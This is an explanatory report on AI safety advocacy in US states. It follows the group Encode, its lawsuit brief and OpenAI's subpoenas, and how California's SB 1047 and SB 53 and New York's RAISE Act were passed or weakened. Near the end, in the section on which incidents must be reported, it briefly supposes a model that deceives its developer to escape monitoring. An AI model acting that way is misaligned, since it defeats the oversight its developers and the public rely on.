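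Partisanship may be a bigger danger than extremism. If voters see a halt as Bernie Sanders's policy, Republicans may become warier of any bill that mentions superintelligence, even a mild one. The Future of Life Institute's invitation to Bannon and ControlAI's search for someone to lobby Republicans are sensible precautions, but both of the bill's lead sponsors are progressives.

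## Encode and coalition campaigning

Encode tries to keep AI safety from becoming one party's cause by recruiting allies who care about AI for other reasons. These allies include social conservatives, Hollywood actors and mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths. Encode itself began as a student network that did not work on catastrophic risk.

### From student network to lobbying group

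Sneha Revanur founded Encode, then called Encode Justice, in July 2020, when she was a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose, California. She was concerned about algorithmic injustice, or unfair decisions made by software, especially in criminal justice. In a May 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, she recalled thinking that the main danger was people trusting AI that wasn't good enough.

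An old version of Encode's website describes the students' workshops on AI for young people in Chicago, their seven policy memos for Congress, and their testimony to state legislatures and city councils in favor of restricting facial recognition. Members also went to Washington for weeks of lobbying.

Revanur changed her mind about the larger risks of AI after ChatGPT came out in her first year of college. Friends had tried and failed to persuade her, but using language models every day convinced her that she had badly underestimated the technology. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute later argued in a joint letter that nobody had to choose between working on present and future harms. In June 2024, Revanur (2024) posted a youth appeal for world leaders to set AI safeguards by 2030.

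By that December the group had more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries, according to Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024). Revanur found it hard to turn their energy into political results. The network could get people to phone their member of Congress, but organizing unpaid high school and college students took a lot of work for what it achieved.

Phone calls can still help, since Bergan and Cole found in an experiment that contact from constituents can win votes, but the caller has to live in the legislator's district. Even if half of Encode's volunteers lived in the United States, there would be only about one for each House district.

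Encode had told a federal court that it represented a movement of young people, but by 2026 Revanur had come to think that views on AI were too varied, and often too vague, for anyone to claim to speak for the public. She now prefers to bring in groups that already have a position and let them speak for themselves.

Encode's *Our values and priorities* lists three aims: preventing AI-enabled catastrophe, keeping children and families safe online, and preventing extreme concentration of power. On concentration of power, Revanur worries that the White House will understand how powerful AI is before Congress and the courts do. She wants those two branches to adopt AI faster so that they can keep up.

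### Staff and funders

Encode had three full-time employees in October 2025, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Revanur was not one of them because she was still in college. By mid-2026, Encode listed ten people, seven in Washington and one each in San Francisco, Sacramento and Boston. Revanur is president, and Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen are co-executive directors.

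Several of Encode's staff came from government or other safety groups. According to its staff biographies, its two lawyers, Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail, previously worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and McGrail also advised the deputy secretary of commerce. Seve Christian, who directs California policy, worked in the state legislature for seven years and was the lead staffer on SB 53, the frontier AI law that Encode co-sponsored. Like ordinary lobbying groups, Encode now hires legislative aides for their contacts and experience.

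Encode's funders reflect both halves of its history. Some, such as Prince Harry and Meghan's Archewell Foundation and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, support young people or responsible technology. Others, such as the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are AI safety donors. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies. The rule does not mention investors in those companies, such as Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor.

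### How Encode builds a coalition

Encode looks for people who already have a stake in AI policy and finds a demand they can all support. It also decides in advance what it will not concede. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that people with different goals are much easier to unite against a common enemy than behind a common proposal.

The campaign against federal preemption of state AI laws suited this method well because every partner wanted states to stay free to act, even though each cared about a different kind of law. Revanur has said more about the partners' motives than about their work, but each partner's potential contribution is fairly easy to infer.

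| Partner | Its stake | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Social conservatives | Protecting families and human values from technology companies | A hearing from Republicans, who controlled Congress |
| Bereaved mothers | Rules on AI companions | First-hand accounts of harm |
| Singers and actors | Protection from voice cloning | Publicity, and a local industry that legislators from Tennessee and California want to protect |
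| Safety researchers and advocates | State laws on catastrophic risk | Technical arguments and analysis of bill text |

Encode's own role was largely to coordinate allies. Revanur says the monthly calls Billen runs engage hundreds of them. She thinks trust matters as much as organization. An ally who dislikes a line in a bill can phone Encode for an explanation and, after a year of working together, will often accept it.

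It is hard to say how much difference this made. Encode claims on its website that it built the coalition and still runs it, while Revanur said more modestly that it had contributed alongside Americans for Responsible Innovation and others. She also said that supporters of preemption could not agree on what should replace the state laws. If she is right, the coalition succeeded partly because its opponents were divided.

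The fixed limits are meant to keep a broad coalition from pulling Encode away from its aims. When partners ask it to support a child-safety bill, for example, Calvin checks what the bill would do to free speech. In the SB 53 negotiations, Encode dropped its demand for third-party audits but insisted that the bill require developers to disclose risks from models they use only internally. It then lobbied for audits in Illinois.

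The main weakness of such a coalition is that opponents can try to satisfy its members one at a time. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would still let states pass laws to protect children. Bereaved parents would lose little under such a deal, but safety groups would lose the state laws they had worked for. Revanur said in May 2026 that no proposal had yet come close to satisfying any key partner.

### Deepfakes and nuclear weapons

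Two of Encode's federal successes did not involve regulating frontier developers. One was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated fakes (deepfakes). Encode says it helped pass the law. In a press release before the law passed, Encode (2024) claimed to be "spearheading" federal legislation against AI-enabled sexual exploitation.

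Encode helped pass the Take It Down Act, but the bill would very likely have passed without the group. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led it, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The campaign may have done more for Encode than for the bill, since it gave the group experience working with Republicans and with families shortly before the first preemption fight.

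The law requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid complaint. Civil liberties groups warned that people could use false complaints to censor lawful material. Encode supported the bill despite these warnings and its own concern for free speech.

The nuclear measure was part of the fiscal year 2025 defense bill, which became law in December 2024. The measure made it US policy that AI must not compromise nuclear safeguards and that launching a nuclear weapon must require positive human action by the president. According to Encode's press release, the military may still use AI for early warning and strategic communications.

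Encode calls this "our provision", and its staff biographies credit Gandhi with leading the effort, but it offers no draft or letter showing who wrote the text. Encode also exaggerates in its press release by calling the provision the first US policy on AI in nuclear command. The Pentagon had promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop", and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision was still useful because a later administration would find it harder to drop a policy that Congress had written into law.

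Encode also says it secured language in a Senate report on defense spending for 2026. The text directed DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to prioritize research on AI reliability, interpretability and hardware security before the military deploys AI in defense systems. Agencies usually take such language seriously, even though it is not law, because the committee that writes it helps set their budgets.

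### The brief against OpenAI's restructuring

Encode's conflict with OpenAI began in court. In December 2024 OpenAI, then controlled by a nonprofit, planned to transfer control to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had since started a competitor, was already suing to stop the change. On December 27 Encode asked to file an amicus brief, a legal argument from someone who is not a party to the case, supporting only Musk's request to block the restructuring.

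The brief argued that the change would weaken safety because the nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to its charitable mission, while directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to the public. It said OpenAI might lose two safeguards. The first was its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and start helping it, which a company that owed its investors a return might find hard to keep. The second was the nonprofit board's power to cancel all equity in the company if safety required it.

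Encode also argued that control over AGI was a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. OpenAI had warned investors that money might mean little after AGI, so no payment was certain to compensate the nonprofit. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supported the brief.

The court accepted Encode's amicus brief, although it later refused one from former OpenAI employees, according to the forum post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*. The judge declined to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial but agreed to hear the case sooner. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

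The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, kept a 26% stake in the company and formal authority over it, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. But its board largely overlaps with the company's, so critics doubt that the foundation is independent. Encode considers the result a partial success for its brief and for Not For Private Gain, a campaign it co-led. The attorneys general, who had legal power over the restructuring, probably deserve most of the credit, though the critics may have made it easier for them to demand changes.

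### The subpoenas

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August 2025, one on Encode and one on Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. At the time, Encode was lobbying for SB 53, which the California legislature was still considering.

thezvi's *OpenAI #15* reproduces all nine of OpenAI's requests. Six concerned Musk, his associates, Meta or attempts to buy OpenAI. In the other three, which were much broader, OpenAI asked for a list of everyone who had funded Encode, with amounts and dates, all documents about OpenAI's governance, and all documents and communications about SB 53. The last request could have exposed Encode's conversations with legislators and with current or former OpenAI employees.

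Calvin waited until Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53 before publishing his account on October 10. He accused OpenAI of using its dispute with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. He said Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the subpoena a routine step. He said Encode had joined the litigation on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. He denied that the subpoena was about SB 53, which he said OpenAI had not opposed. He added that lawyers normally begin with broad requests and narrow them in negotiation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary asked whether the critics' backers held stakes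 in competitors.

The questions about funding had some basis. Tallinn had invested in Anthropic, and Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. These links help explain why OpenAI asked, but they do not show that Musk or Anthropic was directing Encode.

The other requests are much harder to defend. OpenAI could reasonably have asked whether Musk was involved in SB 53, but it asked for everything Encode had on the bill. It also subpoenaed the Midas Project, Eko and LASST, three other groups that had criticized the restructuring. Joining the lawsuit cannot explain those subpoenas, because none of the three had filed a brief in Musk's case, according to Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later collaborated with several of the groups.

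OpenAI may instead have hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. The journalist Timothy Lee found that plausible, although he said he had never seen a company do this in 20 years of covering such cases. But Kwon defended the requests after they became public, so OpenAI's leadership at least accepted them afterward.

Calvin's account drew about six million views. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his whole career at risk. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised some of the company's safety work but criticized the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work.

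OpenAI got no documents from Encode, which objected to the subpoena and, by Calvin's account, never heard back. Kwon said only that Encode's side had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that the period for gathering evidence had closed. Encode's staff still had to worry that private messages with legislators might leak during the last weeks of a campaign, and Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life. The episode also made Encode, a very small group, much better known.

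Revanur chose not to prolong the dispute with OpenAI because Encode would keep meeting the company's lobbyists in Washington and the state capitals. She said publicly that OpenAI's worry about collusion was reasonable and that the company wanted to be a force for good. Her interviewer at 80,000 Hours thought this sounded like appeasement.

In 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that required third-party audits. Revanur thought Encode's good-faith criticism might have contributed to that decision, but gave more weight to pressure from OpenAI's employees and to the company's realization that fighting all regulation was not working.

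### Regulatory capacity

Encode worked on laws in California and New York that require companies to write safety plans. Revanur concedes that many companies were already doing so, but argues that "the real win" is that the laws build regulatory capacity in states that can act quickly if the federal government does not. By capacity, she means officials with the expertise, legal powers and information to regulate AI.

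Her argument resembles Green-Lowe's case for drafting a federal bill before a disaster, since no government can hire and train AI specialists within weeks of a crisis. If a new office needs 18 months to recruit staff and learn how the companies work, a state that already has one avoids that delay.

SB 53 deliberately overlaps with what companies already do, since one of Encode's favorite methods is to require all developers to do what a few do voluntarily. Critics can argue that a law which mostly repeats existing practice gives officials little to practice on. But SB 53 also added a secure channel for employees to warn the state about risks from models that a company uses only internally.

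The bigger problem is that a law does not create expertise by itself. Revanur acknowledges that states often have fewer AI experts than the federal government and weaker security for sensitive information. Encode therefore lobbies on how California and New York staff and fund the offices that enforce their laws. An office adds very little capacity if nobody there can assess the incident reports it receives.

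A weak law could also do harm if other legislatures treat it as sufficient. Revanur points to Illinois, whose legislature required the audits that California had dropped. This shows that a modest first law need not stop a later state from going further, but it is not evidence of regulatory capacity, because the Illinois law did not depend on California officials having learned anything from enforcing California's law. Better evidence would be a state office that used a company's reports to find a danger and made the company fix it.

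Revanur also thinks the state laws give Encode more leverage in Washington, because opponents of preemption can reject any federal law weaker than the ones states already have. But Congress could take away the states' power to act, and the expertise they had built up would then be of little use.

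## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 53 was the first of the state laws that Encode now defends in Washington. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which works mainly on economic policy, sponsored both, joined by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund on SB 1047 and the Secure AI Project on SB 53.

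### What the sponsors did

Sponsoring a California bill gives an outside group a role in negotiating it. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode was in the room for many of the negotiations on both bills, which outside groups can rarely do in other states. Wiener still made the final decisions.

Encode, a sponsor of SB 1047, won over labor unions and Hollywood actors and coordinated letters of support. Nathan Calvin, then at the Action Fund, helped shape the bill, according to an 80,000 Hours interview. He later moved to Encode, so the SB 53 campaign could still draw on his experience even though the Action Fund was no longer a sponsor.

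### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) calls it the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier AI. The bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million.

The bill would have put duties on developers at each stage of a model's life, according to *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example through a cyberattack on infrastructure. Releasing the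 model would have been illegal if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer would also have had to hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut that customer off.

The committee's staff rightly wrote that none of this amounted to licensing. But the attorney general could have sued a developer that misjudged what counted as an unreasonable risk. The fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and then $300 million.

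According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, the most controversial parts of SB 1047 were its liability provisions, shutdown requirement, monitoring of cloud customers and fixed computing threshold. Open-source developers worried that the shutdown rule would apply to copies other people had already downloaded. The committee's staff replied, correctly, that the rule covered only copies the developer controlled. But the bill would still have required developers to have reasonable safeguards against harm from versions other people had modified.

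### Amendments, votes and the veto

The Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. In August 2024 Wiener made several concessions to critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google, and adopted some of Anthropic's suggestions, according to *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*. He dropped a planned new agency but kept a smaller Board of Frontier Models within an existing agency. He also limited liability to cases where a model had caused real harm or an imminent danger, so a company would not have been fined for skipping safety tests alone.

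Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to techyes.pages.dev's *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) counted Anthropic as a supporter, which slightly overstates the support in that letter. Elon Musk, the newspaper's editorial board, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill.

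Opponents of SB 1047 included the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and some Democratic members of Congress. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*.

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy, a legislative tracking site. The day after the Assembly vote, the Los Angeles Times reported only 41 votes in favor, the minimum needed to pass. Other members probably added their votes after the bill had passed.

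In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost. He wrote that this could give people a "false sense of security" because small, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and did not rest on enough evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that the state might have to act without Congress.

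Wiener replied that he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. His office's response, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, includes statements from all three sponsors. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the power of a wealthy tech industry.

Newsom probably vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 mainly because it banned some releases and imposed special penalties for harm a model caused, though he never said so. SB 53 did neither and asked much less of companies. Model size is unlikely to have been his main objection, because SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and also applies regardless of where a system operates, though it exempts more companies by adding a revenue test. Trade associations quoted his veto message against SB 53, and he signed it anyway.

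### The governor's working group

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead a working group on frontier AI. The group published its final report in June 2025.

The report endorsed no particular bill, but legislators could easily turn its recommendations into one. It recommended that companies disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that developers report serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who warn of dangers even when nobody has broken a law. It pointed to the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. It also called outside risk assessment "essential" and said that computing thresholds were best used, if at all, as a first filter. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and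 Consumer Protection, summarizes these findings.

The report was very useful to the sponsors because Newsom had asked for policy based on evidence, and his own experts had now recommended much of what the sponsors wanted. In its letter of support, the Secure AI Project matched four of the report's recommendations with provisions of SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's office also presented the bill as enacting the experts' recommendations, which would have made another veto awkward.

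### How SB 53 changed on the way

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the report was ready. At first the bill dealt with whistleblower protection and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups that he had carried over from SB 1047. Three Senate committees approved it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May.

That vote is a poor measure of support for regulating frontier developers, because Wiener did not add the bill's main duties for them until July 8. The new text required developers to publish safety plans and reports on new models, and to tell the attorney general about serious incidents. It left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, ban on risky releases and rules for cloud companies, as well as the board it would have created.

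On July 16 the Assembly privacy committee took up the bill, and Wiener agreed to toughen it with yearly outside audits from 2030, a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers, and fines of up to $10 million for the worst repeat violations. Developers would also have had to report when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds. The amendments exempted companies with revenue of $100 million or less, to spare startups. The committee's staff took that figure from a proposal by Anthropic.

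By September 5 Wiener had removed the audits and the duty to report crossed thresholds. He had also raised the revenue test to $500 million, capped fines at $1 million and redirected incident reports from the attorney general to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists eight trade groups as still opposed, including TechNet and the state chamber of commerce. Revanur says OpenAI also lobbied against the bill in private, but the company denies opposing it. Supporters included the state's main labor federation, the California Democratic Party, the University of California and many AI safety groups.

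In the Assembly, 59 members voted for the final bill, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. The Senate then approved it by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, almost the same margin as for SB 1047 a year earlier. Weakening the bill therefore won some votes in the Assembly and none in the Senate, but the legislature had already passed the stronger SB 1047, which failed because the governor vetoed it.

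### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

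Employees who work on severe risks can take their concerns to the attorney general or federal authorities, and the company may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously within the company, and must update them monthly on its response.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
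| Harm the bill aims to prevent | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Cloud companies | Must check large customers | No duties |
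| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| When fines apply | After harm or an imminent danger | After a violation, even without harm |

SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 on nearly every row, but stronger on the last. It lets the attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own published promises, even if no one has been hurt yet. The amended SB 1047 would not have allowed this.

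However, the developer writes its own promises. Suppose a company has pledged not to release a model that helps people make pathogens unless it has a reliable filter, and the filter fails its tests. Releasing the model anyway would break the law. But the company could first weaken the pledge, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore allows a company to abandon a safety practice if it discloses the change.

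The fines are small for companies this size. Even for a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the civil penalties do not apply to them.

### Whose requests ended up in the law

Industry's influence on changes to the text of SB 53 is much better documented than the sponsors'. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups sent Wiener a long list of objections, which committee staff reproduced, and the signed law resolves most of them.

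| What the trade groups wanted in July | What the final law does |
|---|---|
| Contractors kept out of the definition of "employee" but protected under a separate term | Leaves contractors out altogether, and covers only employees who work on severe risks |
| Model cards (the summaries companies already publish) in place of a new report | Accepts them if they contain the required information |
| No power for the attorney general to redefine who is covered | Leaves changes to the legislature, on a state department's advice |
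| Less detail in published safety plans | Drops the words "specific detail" |
| No responsibility for risks from public information or minor contributions | Excludes both |
| Penalties only for deliberately false statements | Protects statements made reasonably and in good faith |
| At least 60 days to fix violations without penalty | Gives no such grace period |
| Coverage based on risk, not developer size | Keeps the size thresholds |

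Wiener may have had other reasons for some of these changes, such as satisfying the governor's office. But so many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The trade groups gave up little in return, since they still opposed the bill.

The sponsors' best claim to influence concerns the provision on models that companies use only internally. Revanur says Encode kept it in the bill by negotiating hard against companies that wanted it out. It survived in a weaker form, since the July text would have required developers to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, while the law lets them send confidential summaries to the state. The working group had also discussed internal use, so Encode was not the provision's only advocate. The provision still matters because, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer, no major developer was publishing such assessments when Wiener proposed it.

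Audits are a less convincing example of what the sponsors fought for. Revanur described them as central to the original bill, but neither the version the Senate passed nor the July 8 text required them. The audit requirement was in SB 53 for about seven weeks. The committee's staff cited the working group and New York's bill to justify adding it, and did not mention the sponsors.

Safety groups had a broader influence on how legislators thought about the subject. To explain the risks, the committee's staff quoted Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and cited the center's statement on the risk of extinction. The center is the Action Fund's affiliated charity. This fits Hall and Deardorff's view of lobbying as help for allies, since the committee's staff needed material and Wiener hardly needed persuading.

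The sponsors probably made SB 53 somewhat stronger and helped build its coalition. There is less evidence that they decided whether it passed. After the veto, Newsom needed something to show for his promise to act, and Wiener had his own reasons to try again.

### Did SB 1047 have to fail first?

Qureshi, who interviewed Revanur, summarized her argument as "SB-1047 had to fail so SB-53 could succeed". Revanur's own claim was more cautious and concerned the first campaign rather than the veto. She said one could argue that SB 53 would not have passed as it did without SB 1047.

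Good evidence supports her version. The first campaign left the sponsors with allies and a working relationship with Wiener's office. It also led Newsom to convene the experts whose report became the basis for SB 53. SB 1047 also made SB 53 look moderate. Committee staff called SB 53 a "light-touch" approach and more than once pointed out that, unlike SB 1047, it did not require developers to be able to shut models down. Adam Billen of Encode discussed the same contrast in TechCrunch's *Why California’s new AI safety law succeeded where SB 1047 failed*, which describes the new approach as "transparency without liability."

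The stronger claim, that SB 1047 had to fail, is much less convincing. If Newsom had signed it, California would have had a stricter law a year earlier and little need for SB 53. A bill like SB 53 might also well have become law in 2024. The legislature approved a much tougher bill that year, so it would very likely have approved a milder one. Newsom wrote in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted", so he might well have signed a bill that required little else.

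This is hard to judge because other things had also changed by 2025. Revanur acknowledges that new reasoning models, which work through problems step by step, had made Sacramento more anxious about AI. Newsom also had his experts' report by then. New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025 without an earlier veto in that state, although the bill's drafters had learned from the fight over SB 1047. According to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*, the governor then agreed to sign it only with changes, which brought it close to SB 53.

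Advocates elsewhere should therefore be careful about copying the sequence. An ambitious bill that fails can help the next one if the governor responds by asking experts what to do. Another governor might veto it and do nothing more, or be less willing to revisit the subject.

### The law in force

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers publish their safety frameworks on their own websites rather than filing them with the state. In December 2025, Anthropic released a framework written for the law.

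The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The audits that Wiener removed from the bill would have addressed this kind of dispute, since auditors would have had to flag any part of a framework that was too unclear to check. Under the law as passed, only the attorney general can sue for a fine in such a case.

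Outsiders can see much less of what companies send to the state. Incident reports, internal risk summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish yearly summaries without company names. Until then, the public has no regular way to learn how many incidents companies have reported.

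Developers may report very few incidents under SB 53 because the final law defines an incident narrowly. A developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt, though the bill's July text would have required it. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that counts as an incident only if it happens outside a test and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

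It is also unclear how well California can assess the reports it does get. The state's Department of Justice, which expected to review the incident reports, estimated that it would need eight more staff at about $2 million a year and said it could not absorb the cost. Wiener then gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The last Senate analysis before the final vote included no cost estimate for that office.

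## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York and Illinois have followed California in passing frontier AI laws. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and, after the governor rewrote it, closely resembles California's SB 53. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Supporters see each state's law as raising the standard for the next, a pattern that fits Illinois well but not New York.

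### The Secure AI Project

The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, works on such bills in several states. According to Longterm Wiki, it wants laws that make large developers publish safety plans, that protect whistleblowers, and that give companies a reason to reduce risk. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and its policy director also came from there. The group does not name its donors.

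It often works alongside Encode. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) used public records to trace their campaigns in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. In each state the two groups hired local lobbyists, and Republican legislators then introduced a bill that would make AI companies publish safety plans. In Nebraska the groups hired the same firm within days of each other in early January, and the bill was introduced on January 15. The groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there by mid-March. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Representative Doug Fiefia, who introduced the bill days later.

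The groups also try to convince legislators that voters care. Encode commissioned a poll in Utah and used the results in mass texts urging voters to contact their representatives. In Tennessee the two groups run a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which relies heavily on another commissioned poll. Such polls are weak evidence of what voters want, since the campaign chooses the questions, but they may reassure a legislator that supporting the bill is politically safe.

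The Examiner, a conservative outlet, presented all this as left-wing influence on Republican states. But these are ordinary lobbying tactics, and the timing does not show whether the groups brought the bills to legislators or hired lobbyists to help legislators who had already decided to act. A Secure AI Project spokesman said elected officials often approach the group first.

### How New York wrote its bill

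Alex Bores, a Democratic Assembly member with a background in computer science, wanted to revive some of the ideas in SB 1047, according to Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. He wrote a first draft of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in August 2024, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He sent it to all the major developers for comment, then wrote a second draft in December and asked for their comments again, according to Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025). Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill in the state Senate in March 2025.

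The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, listed itself, Encode, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters. Bores has described the companies' part in the drafting, but the advocates' contribution to the text is much less clear.

The bill lost several provisions before the final vote. The March version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, show the auditor unredacted documents and publish the auditor's report with limited redactions. It also protected employees and contractors from retaliation if they warned of serious danger, even if the company had broken no law. The maximum fine was 5% of the cost of the computing used to train a developer's frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones.

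The New York State Senate's first revision replaced the percentages with flat maximums of $10 million and $30 million. That lowered the maximum for developers that had spent more than $200 million on training and raised it for the rest. The second revision removed both the audits and the employee protections. The printed versions of the bill show that the audits were already gone from the text legislators passed in June 2025, although the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York passed an audit requirement and later removed it. Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the bill in other ways.

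The version that the New York State Senate and Assembly passed was still much stricter than SB 53. It barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The ban also covered a company's own use of the model, except for training, testing and similar work. The developer would have first judged whether a risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could then have sued for a fine or a court order.

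### The governor's rewrite

Hochul had until December 20 to sign or veto the bill, and the industry lobbied hard before then. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Lapowsky reports in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an* that a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. That is several times what Encode and the Secure AI Project spent in Nebraska. The firm also helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that attacked Bores, by then a candidate for Congress, and donated to Hochul's reelection campaign, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

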